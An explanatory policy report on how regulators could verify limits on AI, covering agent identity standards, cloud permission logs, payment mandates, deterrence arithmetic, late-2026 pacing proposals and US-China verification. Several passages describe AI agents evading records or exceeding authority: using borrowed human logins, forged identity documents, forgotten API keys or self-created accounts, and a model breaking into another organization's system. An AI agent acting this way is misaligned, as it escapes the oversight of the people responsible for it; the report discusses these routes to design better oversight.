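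The paper received more than 600 formal responses. NIST followed it with a blog post in August and another in October, Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The program for a November 10 talk, Galluzzo (2026), *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, still listed the demonstration as "planned." The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains OpenID Connect, told NIST in March that the identity systems agents rely on were "still maturing."

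Doug Cossa, a senior intelligence official, said in August that the US government also had no unified way to establish the identity of its own AI agents across agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026). At the end of 2026, the underlying login standards are widely used, but most of the additions for agents are proposals or early products.

### What a cloud account permits and what it logs

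A cloud account usually has a *permission policy*, which lists what each user or program may do with which files and machines. It can also keep an *access log* with the time of each request, the credential used and the action taken. For the bridge job, they might look like this:

| | Permission policy | Access log |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | May start up to 80 | Ran 80 for 25 hours |
| Files | May read the bridge folder and save results | Read 312 files and saved 40 |
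| Accounts | May create new users | No activity |

The agent could have created a second account for itself at any time, and that is part of its authority whether or not it ever does so. An inspector who read only the log would miss this and find nothing wrong. The inspector needs the log as well as the policy, because actions can go beyond what the policy allows, as the attack on Hugging Face did. As with the accounting firms' settings, the inspector also needs the policy's history.

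Limits in different systems may not match. The mandate capped the agent's purchase at $5,000, but the cloud provider might bill the firm for extra use at the end of the month. If the cloud permission policy didn't limit the number of chips, the agent could start 8,000 of them and use another $5,000 worth in about 16 minutes. The payment company wouldn't see the extra charges until the bill arrived. A regulator that wanted to cap an agent's spending would have to check both the mandate and that policy.

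The log may also fail to show who acted. Many firms give an agent an API key, which works like a password for software. NIST's August post, *Back to the Future*, points out that anyone with the key can use it and that such keys typically give broad access to a service. People often leave them unprotected in files and logs. An agent may find a forgotten key and use it to get more access than its owner intended. If three agents and a contractor share one key, the log doesn't show which of them took an action.

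Excessive permissions also make the log harder to interpret. Enterprise Security Tech describes guidance from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and other agencies warning that a compromised agent with too much access could approve payments, change contracts or steal data and still look legitimate. The log would correctly show that the agent had permission for each action. The guidance recommends giving every agent its own identity and narrow permissions.

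Cloud providers already check who their customers are for billing. Those checks would identify the engineering firm but not its agent, and the bridge job would use far too little computing power to appear in any report of large training runs. Chan and colleagues suggest that providers could ask customers who run agents on a large scale to prove that those agents have identifiers or keep logs. Such a request might apply to a company with 100,000 agents, but not to a firm that runs only one.

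Businesses that use the cloud ordinarily have permission policies and access logs, so these are the evidence a regulator is most likely to find today. Their quality varies much more than their availability. According to NIST's August post, granting access only when someone needs it and withdrawing it afterwards is still not universal. In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) explains that they cover how government agencies and cloud providers issue, check and revoke tokens. Better protection would make the logs more reliable, because fewer people could act under someone else's name.

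Chan and colleagues found that several language model providers offered business customers a service that didn't log their prompts and answers, though Google's version kept them for only 72 hours. Without these logs, an inspector might find out when an agent ran but not what anyone had told it to do.

### Three ways around the records

The engineer could give the agent a personal card number and password. The payment company would then record the purchase as the engineer's, and the cloud provider would record the login as the engineer's. An unusually fast series of commands might arouse suspicion but wouldn't prove much, since people also use ordinary scripts. NIST says that lending credentials to agents "has quickly become a common pattern," and that businesses may struggle to tell a customer's agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance is looking at ways to give agents credentials tied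 to their users, but that work is at an early stage.

Institutions could require proof that a human is present for risky actions. Chan and colleagues warn that agents might defeat such checks with forged or stolen identity documents, so a check that works today may fail against a more capable model.

A borrowed login hides the agent, but the agent's owner may still be responsible for what it does. South and colleagues cite a case in which a judge rejected Air Canada's argument that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. If the engineer's agent damages somebody's property, a court may likewise hold the firm responsible. But a regulator that wants to prevent damage by limiting what agents may do needs to know that there is an agent.

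If the firm owned enough chips, its agent could run the simulation without buying anything or logging in anywhere else. To see this, an outsider would need legal access to the firm's records. The same is true of AI developers, so payment records would reveal little about how much authority OpenAI or Anthropic gives its research agents. Chan and colleagues include internal agents in their proposals and consider visibility especially important when banks or cloud providers build agents for themselves.

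**Private copies of open models.** A person who runs an open-weight model on private hardware has no supplier to attach an identifier or keep a log, but their agent may still need to pay for things. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents without an identifier from a trusted operator. An agent might then pretend to be a person browsing the website. They expect many users to choose the service's official software interface anyway, because it is usually easier for agents to use than web pages designed for people. That may be true of ordinary customers, but criminals will tolerate some inconvenience.

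The table shows how these choices would affect the evidence for the bridge job.

| How the agent works | Payment record | Identity record | Cloud log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own credentials and an AP2 mandate | The agent's limits and signature | The agent, its owner and its permissions | The agent's actions |
| The engineer's card and password | An ordinary purchase | The engineer's login | Actions under the engineer's name |
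| On the firm's own servers | None | Only the firm's records | Only the firm's records |
| A private open model that rents chips | A purchase, perhaps with no mention of an agent | Whatever the owner chose to register | Actions on the rented chips only |

The records are therefore most complete for owners who want their agents to be recognizable. They still have some value, because most businesses want to be able to dispute a mistaken payment, and many would accept some paperwork for that. But a government could not count the agents in use from these records, or conclude from records that show no violations that nobody had exceeded a limit.

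### Should banks watch agents as they watch money?

Anti-money-laundering rules already require banks to identify their customers, monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the authorities. A similar law for agents could require payment companies and cloud providers to identify each agent's owner, check the agent's authority and report violations. AP2 produces evidence for disputes among customers, merchants and payment companies, but it doesn't impose these duties.

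A regulator could more easily supervise a limited number of payment companies than every business with an agent. These companies can also act quickly, for example by refusing a payment or suspending an account. But violations are likely to be rare, so these measures would interfere with many legitimate payments.

Some invented numbers show how. Say that agents make 10 million purchases a day and exceed their authority in 100 of them. A monitoring system catches 90 percent of the violations and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

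- correct flags: 100 × 0.9 = 90
- false flags: 9,999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 100,000

Only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each, the system would need more than 1,000 people working eight hours a day. Stricter criteria might reduce the false flags to 1,000 a day but catch only half the violations. Eleven reviewers could then handle the work, and one flag in 21 would be correct, but 50 violations a day would go through. The real rates would depend on the system, but any check for rare violations involves a tradeoff between false flags and missed violations.

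Signed mandates could reduce the errors considerably. If a mandate sets a $5,000 limit and the agent tries to spend $6,000, software can reject the payment without any guesswork. Unclear cases could go to the owner before anyone reports them to the government. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing significant actions until the user confirms them, much as banks freeze an account when they suspect fraud. The engineer could answer a question about a $4,800 purchase in less than a minute. But NIST warns that people who get too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking, so the requests would have to be rare.

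A payment company can check whether a purchase is within the agent's limits, but not whether those limits are too generous. If the engineering firm signs a mandate for $5 million with no further approval, the agent's purchases within that amount will pass every check. A regulator that wanted to prevent this would have to set its own ceiling. That ceiling still wouldn't cover an agent with other kinds of authority, such as permission to delete a hospital's records, because the agent might never buy anything.

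The firm could also divide its $5 million among 1,000 agents with $5,000 each, and each mandate would look harmless. Financial regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Chan and colleagues note that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees US derivatives markets, collects personal information about large traders so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers. A regulator could reliably add up agents' mandates in the same way only if every identifier led to a verified owner.

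Heavy monitoring could also lead users to hide their agents. If banks often blocked declared agents, users would have another reason to let them use a personal login. NIST argues that for consumers the "secure path" also has to be the "easy path." Bank-style duties are therefore best justified for business agents that make large or irreversible payments, where the firm can benefit from a good record and each review can prevent a serious loss.

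### Privacy

An agent that books a person's travel, reads their email and pays their doctor produces a detailed record of that person's life. Chan and colleagues warn that information about agents could amount to information about their users, and that governments or companies might abuse it. Agents may even be easier to watch than people, because so much agent activity passes through a few companies. South and colleagues add that an identity service such as Google's could track an agent across websites. An attacker who broke into the service might get the same information.

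One answer is to reveal less in each transaction. South and colleagues describe credentials that let an agent prove a single fact, for example that it may spend $4,800, without showing the rest of its permissions. AP2 similarly shows each company only the limits it needs to check. An identity service can also give the agent a different pseudonym at each website, so the cloud provider and the travel agency can't combine their records.

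These measures protect users well against curious merchants, but they hinder legitimate oversight. To find out whether one firm controls 1,000 small agents, a regulator has to link records that the pseudonyms keep apart. Someone could hold a list that connects the pseudonyms and release an entry when a court orders it. That would allow investigations, but the list would be a target for hackers and for a government that wanted to ignore the courts.

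Chan and colleagues would give each official only the detail the job requires. Totals would be enough to show how many agents make payments above $1 million. To investigate a particular user, an official might need to show a compelling reason or persuade an independent adjudicator. They also suggest that users could place their records with a trust that represents them, which would help if the trust could actually refuse a request.

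Another objection is that if banks accepted agents only from a few certified companies, those companies could impose intrusive logging or neglect users with unusual needs, such as speakers of less common languages. Chan and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues free security certificates to websites, as a model for certifying agents that people run themselves. This would preserve some choice, but a cheap, automatic certificate would prove little about an agent's behavior and would mainly give investigators a starting point.

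The privacy objection is much stronger for personal agents than for business ones. Companies already have to keep accounts, and an inspector who reads the bridge mandate learns about a purchase of computing, not about the engineer's health or friends. Chan and colleagues suggest prioritizing business use and high-risk services, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens. A law could start with these uses and require larger companies to give their agents separate credentials and to keep mandates and permission histories for a fixed period. Personal agents could remain under voluntary standards. Someone could still use a personal account for business, but an employer doing this on a large scale would need many employees to let it use their accounts, and any of them could report it.

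## Which limits can be enforced

Signed mandates and permission histories would help a regulator enforce some limits on agents, but a government that wants to slow AI still has to decide whether agents are the right thing to limit. The table compares all six quantities on the same five questions, assuming the regulator is a domestic agency with ordinary legal powers and no special access to companies.

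| Quantity | Trace without cooperation? | Measurable? | Attributable? | Seen in time? | Can anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data center capacity | Yes, at large sites | Roughly, from power and cooling | The owner, but often not the user | Yes, months ahead | Yes |
| Training compute | No, only the most that the chips could do | To about 30 percent, with the developer's records | With job or rental records | Only if the developer gives notice | Yes, until the run ends |
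| Public deployment | Yes | Partly, since users and underlying models stay hidden | Yes | Quickly, but after the release | Yes, within hours |
| Open-weight release | Yes | Yes, by testing the file | The publisher, but not later users | Only with notice before publication | Not once people have copied it |
| Internal use | Almost none | With access to logs | With access | Rarely | Yes, by ordering the company to stop |
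| Delegated authority | Seldom, until something goes wrong | No common unit | Sometimes, through accounts | Often after the damage | Yes, by revoking access |

Only capacity does reasonably well on all five.

### The case for limiting what outsiders can see

These answers suggest a simple strategy:

1. A limit restrains a company only if a regulator is likely to detect a breach in time to stop or punish it.
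2. Outsiders can see capacity and releases without a company's cooperation, but very little of its training, internal use or agents' authority.
3. Governments should therefore limit capacity and releases.

The strategy needs few inspectors. It also treats honest and dishonest companies alike, whereas a rule that nobody can check mostly restrains companies that would have behaved well anyway.

But a quantity can be easy to observe and still be a poor measure of danger. If a government froze every company's computing capacity, then even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the same chips could in two years do work that would take nine times as many today. The freeze would also stop companies from adding chips to serve customers. IFP similarly objects that proposals to ban new data centers would slow AI research but also keep people from using AI on other problems.

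Companies can also move their activities out of sight. A cap on sites above 100 megawatts would encourage them to build several smaller ones. Harack and colleagues assume, to be on the safe side, that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centers with little loss of efficiency. Limits on releases have a similar problem. If a ban on sales led the company in Dean and Larsen's example to switch all the chips serving its customers to research, capabilities work could rise from 66 to 85 percent of its compute.

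The strategy's main weakness is in step 2, because a legislature can require disclosure of what outsiders can't see. Tax officials can't observe salaries directly, for example, so they require employers to report them. AI companies already produce some comparable figures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well staff oversee its agents, and how it allocates compute. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, and a legislature could require the same of every large developer. However, the law would reach only companies within its jurisdiction, and inspectors may not be able to share what they find, as METR's redacted assessment showed.

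The case for limiting only visible quantities is therefore fairly weak within one country but much stronger between rival states, since neither can pass laws for the other.

### When does a breach pay?

Detection alone doesn't deter, as Iklé argued. For a company that thinks only about money, a breach pays when

gain > chance of detection × penalty

Suppose a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue could gain $500 million by breaking a rule. Under the EU's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For this company that is $1.5 billion, so the breach would be profitable on average if the chance of detection were below one in three. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, so even if detection were certain, the breach would remain profitable unless a court counted at least 500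 violations.

The next table shows the penalty needed to cancel out the $500 million gain. The chances of detection are invented, but their order follows from how visible each activity is.

| Breach | Chance of detection | Penalty needed | Share of annual revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling a banned model to the public | 95% | $526 million | 1.1% |
| A training run that an auditor might find | 50% | $1 billion | 2% |
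| Internal work that only a whistleblower would report | 10% | $5 billion | 10% |

The EU's maximum fine would deter the public sale and the training run but not the internal work. To deter hidden activities, a legislature would have to raise the penalty well above any in these laws or fund better detection.

A regulator can also reduce the gain by stopping the breach early. Suppose the $500 million comes in evenly over 100 days, and the regulator, if it detects the breach, halts it on day 10. The company then keeps only $50 million if it is caught. The chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 33 to 26 percent. The improvement is modest because the company still keeps the full $500 million if the breach goes undetected.

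Real companies also worry about lawsuits, customers and their executives' reputations, so this arithmetic probably overstates the temptation to break a limit. But regulators may impose much less than the maximum penalty.

Federal penalties might be no higher than California's. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that an earlier federal proposal also set the penalty at $1 million per violation. The draft Great American AI Act, however, defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the draft did not require actual harm, which the state laws generally do. It might therefore have covered the Hugging Face breach, which California's law may not.

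### Detection at the speed of AI progress

How quickly a regulator has to detect a breach depends on how quickly AI is improving. IFP reports that the length of the software engineering tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every seven months. Anthropic took about as long to discover that its model had broken into another organization's system in January. In the three months between California's usual summaries of internal risk, the tasks would become about a third longer:

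2^(3 ÷ 7) ≈ 1.35

Data centers give much earlier warning, more than a year at Abilene. For hidden activities, it would help to tie reports to events as well as to fixed dates. Amodei's proposed legislation would do this by requiring a risk assessment each time a leading model starts training or internal use, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

### The proposals of late 2026

That requirement is one of five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the proposals in Congress. The table also includes Dean and Larsen's plan to reallocate compute.

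| Proposal | What it would limit | Access needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Public release, which would need approval | The model, for independent testing |
| FRONTIER Act | Dangerous models, but with no binding federal safety standards | Findings from independent verifiers |
| SAFE AI Act | Release, internal use, and growth in capabilities or inputs | Government evaluators inside companies |
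| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a new model to improve its successors | Records of who used the model and why |
| Compute reallocation | Share of compute used for capabilities work | Job logs and a full inventory of chips |
| OpenAI's ceilings | Capability itself | The model before its later training, and an agreed test |

The MONITOR Act would be the easiest to police, because anyone could notice an unapproved model on sale, but it would still need a capable agency to decide on approvals. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says a similar check before release would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity," meaning the staff and tools of the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.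 IFP recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for the center, an amount the developer in the earlier example earns in about 15 hours.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene most in companies' internal work. Government evaluators would test models before internal as well as public deployment. The center could also require companies to observe "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs," and Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every seven months, AI could by then complete tasks about six times as long as today's.

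### How much would a waiting period slow?

Amodei wants the law to bar companies, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes partly to pressure from investors. During the wait, Anthropic's staff may still use the model for safety and security work. The company has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

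The effect of making a company wait before using a new model for capabilities research depends on how often it finishes new models. If it finishes one every 120 days, a 14-day wait keeps its newest model out of that research 12 percent of the time, and a 90-day wait does so 75 percent of the time. If AI shortened the interval to 30 days, a 90-day wait would keep researchers three models behind the newest. The rule would become stricter as progress sped up, when it would be most needed.

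Critics who want a full stop find Anthropic's proposed slowdown almost worthless. The mathematician Olle Häggström had earlier compared AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) likens the proposal to slowing down by only 5 kilometers an hour. He supposes that six more generations of models might follow once AI begins to improve itself. A 14-day wait for each would add at most 84 days.

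Anthropic's promise covers the first 14 days "after training," so a law would also have to cover partly trained versions, which a company could otherwise use before training ends. Staff may use the model for safety research during the wait, so an auditor would have to separate safety work from capabilities work, which raises the same difficulties as a compute allocation disclosure.

### Limiting capability itself

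OpenAI's proposal avoids the problem of counting chips or sorting research projects. Its suggested yardstick is *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text after pre-training. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next. Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, then

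perplexity = 1 ÷ (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8)^(1/3) = 4

A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Each company would promise not to go below an agreed value until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The minimum could then be lowered. The education technologist Stephen Downes objects in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that this amounts to saying "there are no limits." The objection seems too harsh if companies really stop when the safeguards are missing, but fair if each company judges its own safeguards.

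One clear advantage of perplexity over training compute is that it falls when a company finds a more efficient way to train. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR commenter who calls perplexity "directionally much better than just compute" for this reason.

Anthropic replied on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by its chief science officer. Kaplan publishes the company's trend in pre-training loss (the logarithm of perplexity) and calls loss an excellent research tool. But he argues that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, be easy to game, and push companies toward more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1-high illustrates the first problem. It was far better than GPT-4o at science questions, but it was probably GPT-4o with added reasoning training, in which case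 the two models had the same perplexity after pre-training.

A regulator also couldn't measure perplexity from outside. It would need the model as it was before reinforcement learning, which companies seldom sell, and test passages the company had not trained on. Companies divide text into tokens differently, so they would have to agree on a common unit. Perplexity looks more useful as one of several figures inspectors collect than as the sole basis for a limit.

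### Regulatory capture and the cost of delay

Several of these ideas come from the companies they would restrict, which raises the suspicion of *regulatory capture*, where an agency ends up serving the industry it regulates. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) supports regulation but opposes leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

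Expensive rules can protect large companies from competition. If evaluators and audits cost $20 million a year, a developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would spend 0.04 percent of it, while one with $200 million would spend 10 percent. Amodei would apply the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small ones. But a smaller developer would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

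Other parts of Amodei's plan fit the suspicion of regulatory capture less well. A waiting period most disadvantages whichever company has the best model. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and says that compliance should not protect companies from liability (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company trying to capture its regulator would probably ask for the opposite on both points. The details, such as how the law defines a "significantly more capable" model, could still favor Anthropic, so someone outside the company should write them.

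David Sacks, who advises President Trump on AI, would rely on product liability instead of an approval system, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic." Liability has an advantage for hidden activities because a court doesn't need to watch them in advance. If an agent pays the wrong supplier, the injured customer brings the evidence. But liability works poorly when victims can't identify whose agent harmed them, as Hugging Face at first could not, or when the damage exceeds everything the company owns. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, which seems better for severe risks.

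Slowing AI could also postpone benefits to people outside the industry, including faster economic growth and new cures, according to IFP. IFP would target only activities that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and would avoid slowing the spread of existing AI. Compute reallocation fits these criteria much better than a freeze on data centers, because customers can keep using the chips. NetChoice, a technology trade group, raised a separate concern about close inspection, telling the Washington Examiner that audits and data sharing could put companies' trade secrets at risk.

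Delay may also help competitors abroad. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. If each 90-day wait set them back a full 90 days, they would lose that lead after two to four generations of models. The actual setback should be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

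### What the United States and China could verify

Congress could create most of the access these proposals need within the United States. The government now relies on older powers, such as the export controls it used against Fable 5. LawAI, a legal research group, says it is a serious problem that officials use questionable authorities not designed for such AI systems, without due process for the company. A new law could fix that, but it would not apply in China.

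Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of international agreement by whether states could verify them immediately or after five years of serious effort.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
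| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centers | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Sharing is politically limited because the sender has to risk the other side misusing what it receives. Limits on weapons are hard to enforce even in the long run because weapons move around and no military wants a rival to examine how its weapons behave.

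Most proposed limits on AI companies would regulate data center computing. A ceiling on training compute, a waiting period and a cap on capabilities research all require one government to know what the other's chips are doing. Intelligence agencies can't reliably find this out alone, so both governments would have to cooperate and install verification equipment.

The ratings are deliberately cautious. Besides efficient training across scattered sites, they are based on the assumptions that algorithms will improve rapidly, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI, and that treaties will regulate even those uses in detail. A less ambitious agreement could be easier to check. Satellites and other national means of monitoring can already show, in broad terms, a rival's investment in computing and power, so the two governments could probably verify a loose cap on very large data centers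 now, but not a precise one.

The preparation may also take too long. Harack and colleagues think a few years of intense work could make rules for data center computing verifiable, but even three years of work starting now would last until the end of 2029. According to IFP, leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. IFP recommends that the US government use its existing talks with China to prepare verification measures and draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability. The two countries have also taken steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which needs no verification equipment because each side decides what to report.

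Nobody can fine China or the United States as a regulator fines a company, so the main penalty for violating such an agreement would be that the other side stopped complying too. That threat is serious only if both sides value the agreement and discover violations quickly. A government that learned of a secret training program six months after it began could resume its own training, but it would start six months behind.
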